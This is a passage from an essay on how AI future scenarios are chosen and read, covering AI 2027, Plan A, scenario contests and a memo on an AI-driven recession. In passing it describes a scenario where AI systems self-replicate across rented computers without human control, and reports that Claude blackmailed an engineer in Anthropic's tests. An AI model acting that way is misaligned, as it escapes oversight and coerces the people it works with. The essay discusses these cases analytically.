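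Convergence Analysis acknowledges that its own work could do harm even without recommending a bad policy. Drawing attention to what advanced AI could do might attract investment and intensify the competition to build dangerous systems. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus complains that talk of imminent AGI has already made governments want the technology and start using unreliable systems in war. Governments had other reasons to want AI, so it is hard to know how much of this the warnings caused.

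### When the year in the title passes

A scenario with a date can also damage its writers' credibility. Ord warns that when forecasters name a year as their median, most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, partly because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* raises the concern that alarming dates exhaust the people who believe them and make later warnings less credible. Marcus says that melodrama draws attention away from existing problems such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography.

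Forecasters of rapid progress can reasonably defend themselves by pointing to the recent record. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well. However, progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*.

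A reasonable forecast can look like a failure. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves at least a 35% chance that AI won't be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If 2028 begins without such AI, many people will conclude that *AI 2027* was wrong about the danger as well as the date, even though a delay of two or three years would leave most of its argument intact.

One of the scenario's authors answered the charge of crying wolf by saying that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. That defends his motives well, but the title can still mislead people. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. His wording is much harder to discredit, though it would make a poor title. A commenter on his essay points out that too much caution can also do harm, since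 people may need warning about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

### One writer and the whole field

Most of these arguments are about what a single writer should do. A former OpenAI researcher probably knows more about AI companies than about hospitals, and may do the most good by writing about an intelligence explosion even if several others already have. But the whole field shouldn't necessarily make the same choice, because the value of another scenario also depends on which ones already exist.

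Suppose that in the earlier example each new scenario about a future brings half the gain of the previous one about that future. The first three scenarios about the extreme future are then worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A fourth is worth about 0.06, less than the 0.095 from the first scenario about the likely future. If a field will produce ten scenarios, the best mix is six about the extreme future and four about the likely one, with a total gain of 1.16. If ten writers each choose as though nobody else were writing, all ten will pick the extreme future, and the total gain will be only 1.00.

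In this example, the field should still write mostly, but not only, about a future with a 5% chance of happening. It should also count nearly identical stories as one kind. Another story in which an American company races a Chinese one to superintelligence would probably add less than the first detailed, year-by-year account of slow disempowerment, even if both futures were equally likely and equally bad.

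Ord applies this reasoning to all work on making AI go well, which he describes as a portfolio. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspects that the specialists who already work on AI risk may be concentrating too much on early arrival. Another commenter disagrees, because much of the specialists' research on problems other than alignment would come too late if AI arrived early. They may both be right, since specialists can talk constantly about early AI while much of their work depends on having more time.

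A large number of catastrophe scenarios doesn't prove that the world is well prepared for catastrophe. A tenth scenario might persuade a minister who ignored the first nine, but it would be much less useful if it only reached people who had read the others. A writer who wants to justify a tenth scenario therefore needs to say who will read it and what they might do differently.

A writer who puts an early year in a title gets most of the attention it attracts, but if the predicted events don't happen by then, everyone who warns about AI may lose some of the public's trust. Each writer therefore has more reason to choose a striking date than is good for the field.

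Scenario writers choose their own subjects, so the field's mix of scenarios mostly results from their separate choices. Funders are in the best position to change that mix. The AI Futures Project may have been right to write its recommendations to governments before writing a version of *AI 2027* with a later date, but a donor who thought the slower version was missing could have paid another team to write it.

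## Attempts to widen the range of published futures

Several groups have tried to change which AI futures people write. Some invite anyone to contribute, and others set rules about what a story may contain, commission particular futures, or work through a list of possibilities. All these methods have produced futures that were scarce before, but each has its own selection effect.

### Open invitations

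An open invitation brings in new writers, but they may still choose the same futures as everyone else. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected short, concrete future histories, partly "to decrease bias in thinking about the future". Participants wrote a draft, asked others which parts were unrealistic, and revised it until few objections remained. But AI Impacts acknowledged that it had no systematic way to make an unbiased selection. By October 2021 it had held two small workshops.

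*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to a two-day online workshop in June 2021. Participants needed neither literary talent nor realistic views, and they could come just to criticise. That made taking part much easier than spending a year on a scenario. But the workshop met in an online space run by LessWrong, so most people who heard about it probably already followed debates about AI risk. Criticism can also narrow the range of a collection while improving each story in it. If most of the critics expect fast progress, they will find more to object to in a story about slow progress.

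According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Kokotajlo and colleagues offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to the *AI 2027* scenario, as well as $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast. They named three existing works that would have qualified as alternatives, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. That title suggests that a scenario could qualify without being very different from *AI 2027*.

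The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have announced any prize winners. None of its 17 blog posts from 2025 mentions one in the title, although the project may have paid writers without saying so. It is therefore unclear which futures, if any, people wrote because of the prize money.

Some people wrote alternatives to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that the shocks in Yitzi's slower version could happen, and said such shocks were part of the reason their median date was later than 2027. Another alternative, the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, departs from the original in mid-2026, when AI systems begin copying themselves across rented computers without human control. About 100,000 are running by November, and 70% of them are only trying to make money. The world is messier than in the original, and constant crises push governments to cooperate sooner. But the scenario still has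 OpenBrain, the Chinese theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, and superintelligence at the end. Writers who respond to a famous scenario may find it easiest to keep most of its plot.

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 tabletop exercises, with different players each time, and the results vary a great deal. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. But most end in superintelligence, and every exercise starts in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Players therefore can't explore a future in which AI stalls before that point.

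Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asked for a large set of competing scenarios, both predictions and plans. He complained that nobody had worked through a rival plan in nearly as much detail as *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project suggests this is because writers who test their own policy in such detail may expose its problems, while testing an opponent's takes a lot of work for little gain. If so, another invitation is unlikely to produce many detailed plans unless somebody also funds them.

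Short fiction is much easier to obtain. A contest for fables about AI received 33–40 entries in about two months, according to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*, and a writing retreat produced about 21 more stories and scripts.

### Rules about what a story may contain

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has tried to increase the supply of hopeful futures. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes media depictions of the future as overwhelmingly dystopian and cites *Star Trek* as proof that optimistic stories can inspire innovation. Boyd's count of film endings gives reason to doubt that depictions of AI are overwhelmingly dystopian, although the students in Budapest did find good AI futures harder to describe than bad ones.

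In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding* reports about 150 submissions. Entrants had to design a plausible and appealing future in which people live alongside AGI. That rule excluded futures where AI progress stalls before AGI, and gave entrants little reason to describe futures with mixed results.

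Adding 150 hopeful worlds to the government planner's ten scenarios from the earlier example would cut the share of catastrophes from 70% to about 4%. The chance of catastrophe in that example was 10%, so the collection would go from greatly over-representing catastrophe to under-representing it, and it would still have no scenario in which AI stalls.

The institute, however, wanted detailed routes to a future worth aiming for, rather than a set of futures that matched the odds, so a fairer test is whether the entries show how to get there. A contest for appealing futures may still do poorly on that test, because entrants who dwell on failed laws and angry voters along the way risk making their worlds less appealing.

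Asking for hopeful futures also doesn't necessarily make them less dramatic. Existential Hope's *$10,000 AI Futures Challenge 2026* asked people to "imagine a future where AI has gone right". Anyone could enter after a free 90-minute course. The challenge offered $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 each for the best visuals and the best transformative technology. A future with only modest improvements, such as slightly better tax offices, would have trouble winning any of these prizes.

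The Future of Life Institute has since adopted a broader rule. Its August 2025 website, *Tomorrow's AI*, presents 13 interactive scenarios in which AI transforms the world for better or worse, and invites readers to decide which paths they prefer. This balances good and bad futures better, but leaves little room for futures where AI doesn't transform the world.

Stanford's *Stories for the Future* banned two common plots rather than requiring happy ones. It brought together 11 science-fiction filmmakers and AI researchers for a day and a half (Levent 2025, *Stories for the Future 2024*). Each researcher worked with a writer to turn a research paper into a scene. The scene had to include AI but couldn't be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is a person.

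This rule addresses the gap that Chubb and colleagues' interviewees described, because it pushes writers away from the usual robot stories without requiring them to be cheerful. A scene about an AI tutor that bores half the class would qualify. But the ban on threats would probably also exclude a story about people slowly losing control of their government. This exclusion matters little in a small workshop, since plenty of other people write about threats, but the rule would be a bad one for a whole field. A single scene also can't show how a society changed over twenty years.

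### Commissioned futures

An organisation can look for a gap in the published futures and pay someone to fill it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, came close to this in 2025 with *AI Pathways*. It chose two futures that people often mentioned but rarely described in detail. In the first, society gets many of the expected benefits of AGI from powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own. The second, which it calls "d/acc", relies on decentralised, democratic technologies that favour defence over attack. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a report on each future, using interviews and comments from 26 named contributors.

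Both reports cover the period to 2035, and the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as neither predictions nor endorsements. They widen the range of published futures, since neither depends on one company or government winning a race to superintelligence. The contributors are less varied than the futures, because people who like an idea are likely to be the ones willing to help describe it. Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term "d/acc", contributed to the report on it. The institute asked Anthony Aguirre to test the tool scenario's weak points in a podcast, but he had already contributed to that report. He also works at the Future of Life Institute, which lists *AI Pathways* among its own projects on positive futures.

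The Foresight Institute made its hopeful futures easier to check than most. It worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 for the eight people who commented best on them. The commenting prize ended in November 2025, but according to *AI Pathways* people can keep forecasting until 2030. If the milestones don't happen, that will show that the world took a different path, but not that the scenarios were impossible or undesirable.

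The AI Futures Project had other reasons for making *Plan A* hopeful. It expects the present race to end in extinction or in control by a tiny group, and it suspects that the heads of AI companies carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. The project didn't want to recommend a lesser evil of its own, so it described an outcome it considered "actually good", believing it could happen if enough people argued for it. *Plan A* also presents four other plans for contrast, which represent the main ways the United States could respond.

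On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander passes on another justification from Kokotajlo, that the plan is supposed to set a minimum standard for other policies. When a politician proposes banning data centres or weakening safety rules, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as *Plan A*. That is a sensible use for a hopeful scenario, but the comparison is fair only if both policies face the same obstacles. *Plan A* assumes that America makes only good choices, and a rival policy would also look better on that assumption.

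*Plan A* delays superintelligence by a decade, but it also does little to fill the shortage of gradual futures, in which institutions have decades to adjust. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy in *Plan A* roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Lists and grids

A list can cover many more futures than a team could write up in full. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstorm posted online, gives each future a name and a few sentences. The author invited readers to suggest more and promised to add any that didn't substantially overlap with the rest and that the author judged at least 0.01% likely. With readers' additions, the list has 73 entries.

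| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| No AGI, because people prevent it | 10 |
| No AGI, because humanity dies out in another way | 3 |
| No AGI, because humanity takes a different path | 4 |
| No AGI, for other reasons | 5 |
| AGI, and people die | 8 |
| AGI, and life is "somewhat normal" | 23 |
| AGI, and people become very different | 11 |
| AGI, and the universe gets optimised | 9 |

People die because of AGI in 8 of the 73 entries, or 11%. This share doesn't measure the danger, because the list gives a future with the minimum 0.01% chance the same space as a likely one. If every entry had only that minimum chance, the whole list would cover less than 1% of the total probability.

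The list still contains few futures in which change is slow. Only one entry is specifically about AGI arriving gradually, over decades or centuries, though a few others, such as steadily improving brain implants, are gradual too. Two entries have an AI turn everyone into paperclips and differ only in whether the AI is conscious. The number of futures in a category depends on how finely the author divides it, and the author divided the exotic futures more finely than the slow ones.

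One reader commented that the entries were all stable end states and stereotypes, and suggested a mixture in which regulators struggle, the economy suffers disruptions, and people adapt through setbacks and close calls. This kind of muddling through is hard to fit into a list whose entries each have one defining idea.

CFG used a grid to make its choices more systematic. It reduced 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone can download a very powerful model. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which eventually became five scenarios with two endings each.

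Users of the grid have to look at combinations they might never have imagined, but most of the selection happens when they discard some. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG says it left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. That choice is reasonable by the importance baseline, but readers who take the five scenarios as a survey of what could happen will get too dark a picture of open models.

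Two of the nine questions compare the United States with China, and a third concerns a treaty that both would have to join. None covers how quickly hospitals and companies adopt AI, so the grid can't distinguish a world where capable AI spreads in three years from one where it takes thirty. CFG considered including the number of users and the loss of jobs, but dropped them because it thought they depended mostly on other factors, such as what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, since they think adoption has its own speed limits. CFG also left out most day-to-day disruption and changes within particular industries, to keep the scenarios manageable for policymakers.

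Outside criticism made one scenario less dramatic. CFG first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After hearing from experts who thought countries might act more cautiously, it added an ending with a long stand-off.

Some of those experts had also worked on other scenarios. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry, but its group of 20 included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios, also contributed. Someone who reads all three works for a range of opinion is partly getting the views of the same people.

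### How far the alternatives have travelled

For most of these projects, figures are available for the number of writers and entries but not readers. The 150 worlds in the Future of Life Institute's contest would have needed about 6,700 visitors each to match the nearly one million people who visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and about 59,000 views each to match 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027*.

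Some attempts aim to change what readers do rather than to reach a large audience. CFG wrote for policymakers, so its work could succeed with a few hundred readers if some of them changed their plans. The Future of Life Institute hoped to inspire real projects. Neither seems to have published a measurement of these effects, though both could start by asking readers after six months what they had done differently.

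*Plan A* is probably the best-known of the recent hopeful scenarios, but it had the unusual advantage that its authors were already famous for *AI 2027* and shared it with Axios first. This attention doesn't guarantee influence, and one reader in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may have reached even more people, because it is on the same website as the race ending. Anyone who came for the catastrophe could read it without looking for another scenario. A gradual third ending there might reach more readers than a separate contest would. The website already links to another version of the story, by David Abecassis, but the link is in the acknowledgements on the "About" page.

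## How to read scenarios drawn from a skewed set

Suppose sudden AI futures have a 20% chance of happening and gradual ones 80%, but a sudden future is ten times as likely as a gradual one to be written about and reach a given reader. The reader then sees 20 sudden scenarios for every 8 gradual ones, so about 71% of the scenarios they read are sudden. A reader who knew about this tenfold difference could correct for it by dividing the 20 by ten, which leaves 2 sudden scenarios for every 8 gradual ones, or 20%.

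If *s* is the share of scenarios that are sudden and *k* is the ratio, the corrected chance is *s*/(*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). With the same 71%, a ratio of 3 gives a chance of about 45%, and a ratio of 30 gives about 8%. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI scenarios. Fairly small differences in the five filters described earlier could produce either figure, because the ratio is about 3 if each filter favours sudden futures by a quarter and 32 if each doubles their chances.

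### Why the count may carry no information

Even this correction wrongly treats scenarios as a biased sample of real futures. Unlike the passengers in the bus survey, who had all ridden a real bus, people writing about 2035 have not experienced it, so they draw on what they expect, fear or have read. At best, dividing by the ratio recovers how often writers expect sudden change.

A count of scenarios is evidence of how likely an outcome is only if the count would change with the likelihood. Suppose sudden change has a 5% chance in one world and a 50% chance in another, and writers in both have seen the same films and read the same papers. If they write seven sudden scenarios out of ten in both worlds, the count can't help a reader work out which world they live in. Real writers do respond to evidence, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did when they revised their dates after METR's November report.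 But a reader will learn more from reading that report than from counting the scenarios it inspired.

Writers' reasons, stated probabilities and past forecasting records are better guides, though any of them can mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025. He later called this "complete gibberish" (quoted in Montgomery and Nelson, *The Rise of the Futurists*, 2020). Reasons are the most useful of the three because a reader can ask what would follow if they were wrong.

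### Ten scenarios, one piece of evidence

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of sudden change (odds of 1 to 4) and then reads ten scenarios. If each scenario rests on an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds, the odds grow 1,024-fold, and the reader should be more than 99% sure of sudden change. If all ten rest on the same piece of evidence, the odds double only once and the probability rises to about 33% (odds of 1 to 2).

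Published AI scenarios are probably closer to the second case. Their writers often share sources and know each other. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, belonged to an informal AI Scenarios Network, founded by Convergence Analysis, whose members met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's work. Such meetings help writers find mistakes, but they also make agreement among the writers less informative. Writers who have never met can also share an assumption, such as that AI research will keep speeding up without running short of computing power for experiments.

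Readers can check whether a new scenario adds any reasoning they hadn't already seen. If it adds only new characters and a different year, it is a repeat. Disagreement within a network can be more informative than agreement, because when people with the same data disagree, they show which questions the data leave open.

### The danger of settling on one case

Even after discounting all the repeats, a reader can still picture the future as one scenario. In a Brookings Institution paper about officials who use fictional scenarios to prepare for AI in war, Montgomery and Nelson warn of anchoring, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for every later one. This is most likely when planners work from a single scenario, but it also happens when they have several and keep returning to one.

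Nancy Kanwisher found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. The stakes could justify writing many such scenarios. But planning for a surprise attack led to weapons on hair-trigger alert and a command structure built for speed, both of which made an accidental war more likely.

Montgomery and Nelson advise policymakers to commission a varied set of scenarios, include commonplace ones, and never assume that any single case is representative. They admit that having several scenarios can make it harder to judge which is most likely. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts what people say about AI by whether it is positive or negative, how effective they think AI is, and where they think it is heading. She uses these categories to compare four common narratives, which she calls hype, doom, denial and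 normalcy. A reader who has seen only hype and doom can use her list to find the other two.

Scenarios are still very good at showing how one change affects another. A table of forecasts can list stolen AI models and public opinion in separate rows, but a story has to show how they are connected. For example, newspapers report a theft, parliament responds, and new security rules at the laboratory make the next theft harder.

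Readers can learn from a scenario even if its events never happen. In 2001 an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. No such attack followed, but the exercise exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal governments, both of which would cause trouble in any large epidemic.

### A reading procedure

These six steps separate what a scenario can teach from what makes it gripping:

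1. Identify the purpose. Decide whether the writers are offering a forecast, one possible case or a recommendation, and judge it as that.
2. Find the turning point, then remove it and see whether the ending survives.
3. List the assumptions that carry the outcome, and ignore details that could change without affecting it.
4. Look for absent actors and ordinary frictions, such as people who would gain by resisting or contracts with three years left to run.
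5. Write the dull version, with the same technology and as much detail, but no climax.
6. Compare the scenario with separate forecasts and with events so far.

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo that alarmed investors under the title *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is a good scenario to practice on because it is short and contains many claims tied to specific dates.

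### The procedure applied to Citrini's memo

According to its preface, the memo is meant to model a "relatively underexplored" scenario and prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses. The writers add at the end that they are certain some of it won't happen. The memo therefore describes one possible case, and its improbability is not a serious fault. For the same reason, nobody should quote its 10.2% unemployment rate as a forecast.

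The memo's turning point is better placed in late 2027, when losses on loans to software companies reach the life insurers that hold the loans. That step turns trouble in a few industries into a financial crisis, and a reader can doubt it while still believing that office workers will lose their jobs. The narrator puts "the point of no return" earlier, in April 2027, when Mastercard reports slower growth in card purchases, partly because shoppers' AI agents are finding better prices. Without that report, the layoffs would still happen, and office workers would still spend less and struggle with their mortgages.

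Most of the company names could change without affecting the outcome, which depends mainly on four assumptions:

- AI replaces well-paid office workers faster than they can find similar work.
- Those workers cut their spending enough to hurt other companies.
- Companies with falling sales buy more AI, not less.
- Governments and central banks don't replace the lost spending in time.

The memo supports the third assumption with an imagined company that cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI spending quadruples while its total costs fall by 14%. This shows how spending on AI could grow during a recession, but not that layoffs would keep causing more layoffs.

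CitriniResearch describes a loop with "no natural brake", but whether that is true depends on how large each round of layoffs is relative to the last, which the memo doesn't give. Suppose 100,000 layoffs lead, through weaker sales and more AI, to another 50,000, then 25,000, and so on. The total never exceeds 200,000. If each round is instead 10% larger than the last, layoffs keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. The memo estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%, but it doesn't estimate how many more jobs would be lost as a result, which could decide whether the loop causes a bad year or a depression. Because this one loop drives most of the events in the scenario, multiplying a separate probability for each event would make the scenario look less likely than it is.

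The most important actor missing from the memo is the customer who saves money. AI agents in the memo push down delivery fees, insurance premiums and estate agents' commissions. The memo describes in detail the revenue that companies lose but gives little attention to what households do with the savings. If a commission on a $500,000 home falls from 2.5% to 1%, somebody keeps $7,500, and other businesses will get some of it.

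The memo includes ordinary frictions, but they mostly delay the bad news. Companies set their 2026 software budgets the year before, and high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters. It includes little about AI agents that make expensive mistakes or regulators who insist on a human signature. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* objects more broadly that the scenario requires every natural countervailing force to fail at once.

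In a dull version, AI might become just as capable, but companies mostly stop hiring rather than fire people. Software sellers accept 30% discounts, and a few go bankrupt. Life insurers write off bad loans over six years. Unemployment rises slowly from 4% to 6%, Congress extends benefits eight months late, and the graduates of 2029 take jobs that graduates a few years earlier would have turned down. Economists later disagree about when the downturn began.

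This version keeps the memo's best idea, that output can grow while most people's pay doesn't. If this version seems as believable as the original, the crash needs separate arguments about insurers and mortgages, because the layoffs alone don't make a crash likely. CFG's Plateau scenario would be a poor substitute because it changes the memo's premise as well as its plot.

The last step is to compare the memo with expert surveys and, for the dates that have already passed, with published figures. The table takes its October figures from ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) and Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), and its November figures from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

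| Late 2026 | In the memo | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings in October | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| White-collar openings | Collapsing | Finance and professional services led October's openings |
| Pay after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Wages up 3% in a year, prices up 3.7% |
| Unemployment | No sharp rise yet | 4.0% in November |

The memo was right about pay but wrong about openings for office workers, which were supposed to be the first clear sign of the crisis. Low unemployment is much weaker evidence against the memo, because its sharp rise in layoffs comes only in 2027. November's figures were also hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell because people left the workforce. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak".

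Traders on the prediction market Kalshi have put a price on something very close to the memo. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), in mid-June they gave a 29% chance that at least three of five things would happen before July 2028:

- unemployment above 10%
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500
- a fall of more than 10% in home values in major cities
- a labour share of gross domestic income below 50%
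- falling consumer prices

The market is only partly a separate forecast, since it exists because of the memo and its traders have probably read it. Only $876 changed hands in a day, so a few people could have moved the price. The contract also pays out whatever the cause, so a crash brought on by a war would count, and labour's share of income can fall below half even during a boom.

Forecasters who weren't responding to the memo provide a better check. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. But *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported that in November the forecasting firm Oxford Economics forecast a "deep and painful" American recession. Octagon AI also describes a downside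 case from the consultancy Deloitte in which unemployment reaches 6.5% because companies overspend on AI and then pull back.

A reader could therefore reject the memo's timetable and still prepare for a severe recession, perhaps one with a different cause. The harder tests of the timetable come in 2027. If it is right, output will have shrunk for two quarters in a row by the middle of the year, and new unemployment claims will reach 487,000 in the third quarter.

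### Dismissing a future because it is dramatic

Readers who learn to distrust exciting stories may treat excitement as a sign that a story is false. In the opening example, someone who gave sudden change a 20% chance and then read many scenarios about it should stay at 20% if those scenarios carry no information. Dropping to 5% would require evidence against sudden change. A reader who has already corrected for good-story bias shouldn't correct for it again.

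Montgomery and Nelson also warn against treating a small probability as if it were zero. Before the September 2001 attacks, American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but didn't act on them because they thought such a plot was highly unlikely.

The paper's own test of plausibility could lead to the same mistake. It advises writers to change as little about the world as possible, and its examples of excessive assumptions include machine learning methods that don't yet exist. A reader who applied that rule strictly in 2020 would have rejected an accurate description of today's coding agents, which depend partly on training methods that researchers developed later.

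Some advice on reading about AI also scrutinizes dramatic futures much more than calm ones. AI and Faith's *A Guide to Reading AI Speculative Pieces* usefully lists warning signs, such as treating breakthroughs as inevitable or giving one outcome instead of a range, but nearly all its examples are ways to overstate change. It mentions that the *AI 2027* team pushed its dates back in January 2026, but not that in April and August the same forecasters moved them earlier.

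Fergnani, in *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future*, sensibly asks people who predict catastrophe to spell out the chain of events. He argues that language models are unlikely to show certain human behaviours unless people program them to. But Claude blackmailed an engineer in Anthropic's tests without being programmed to. He also wants every extreme future to be presented with an equally extreme opposite. That would give readers a wider range of futures, but it could make a 2% chance look like a 50% chance.

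Readers should put a calm scenario through the same six steps, but write an exciting version in the fifth. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change, for example, depends heavily on organisations needing decades to reorganise around AI. One actor to look for is a new company that has nothing to reorganise. In the exciting version, such companies take most of their older rivals' customers within four years.
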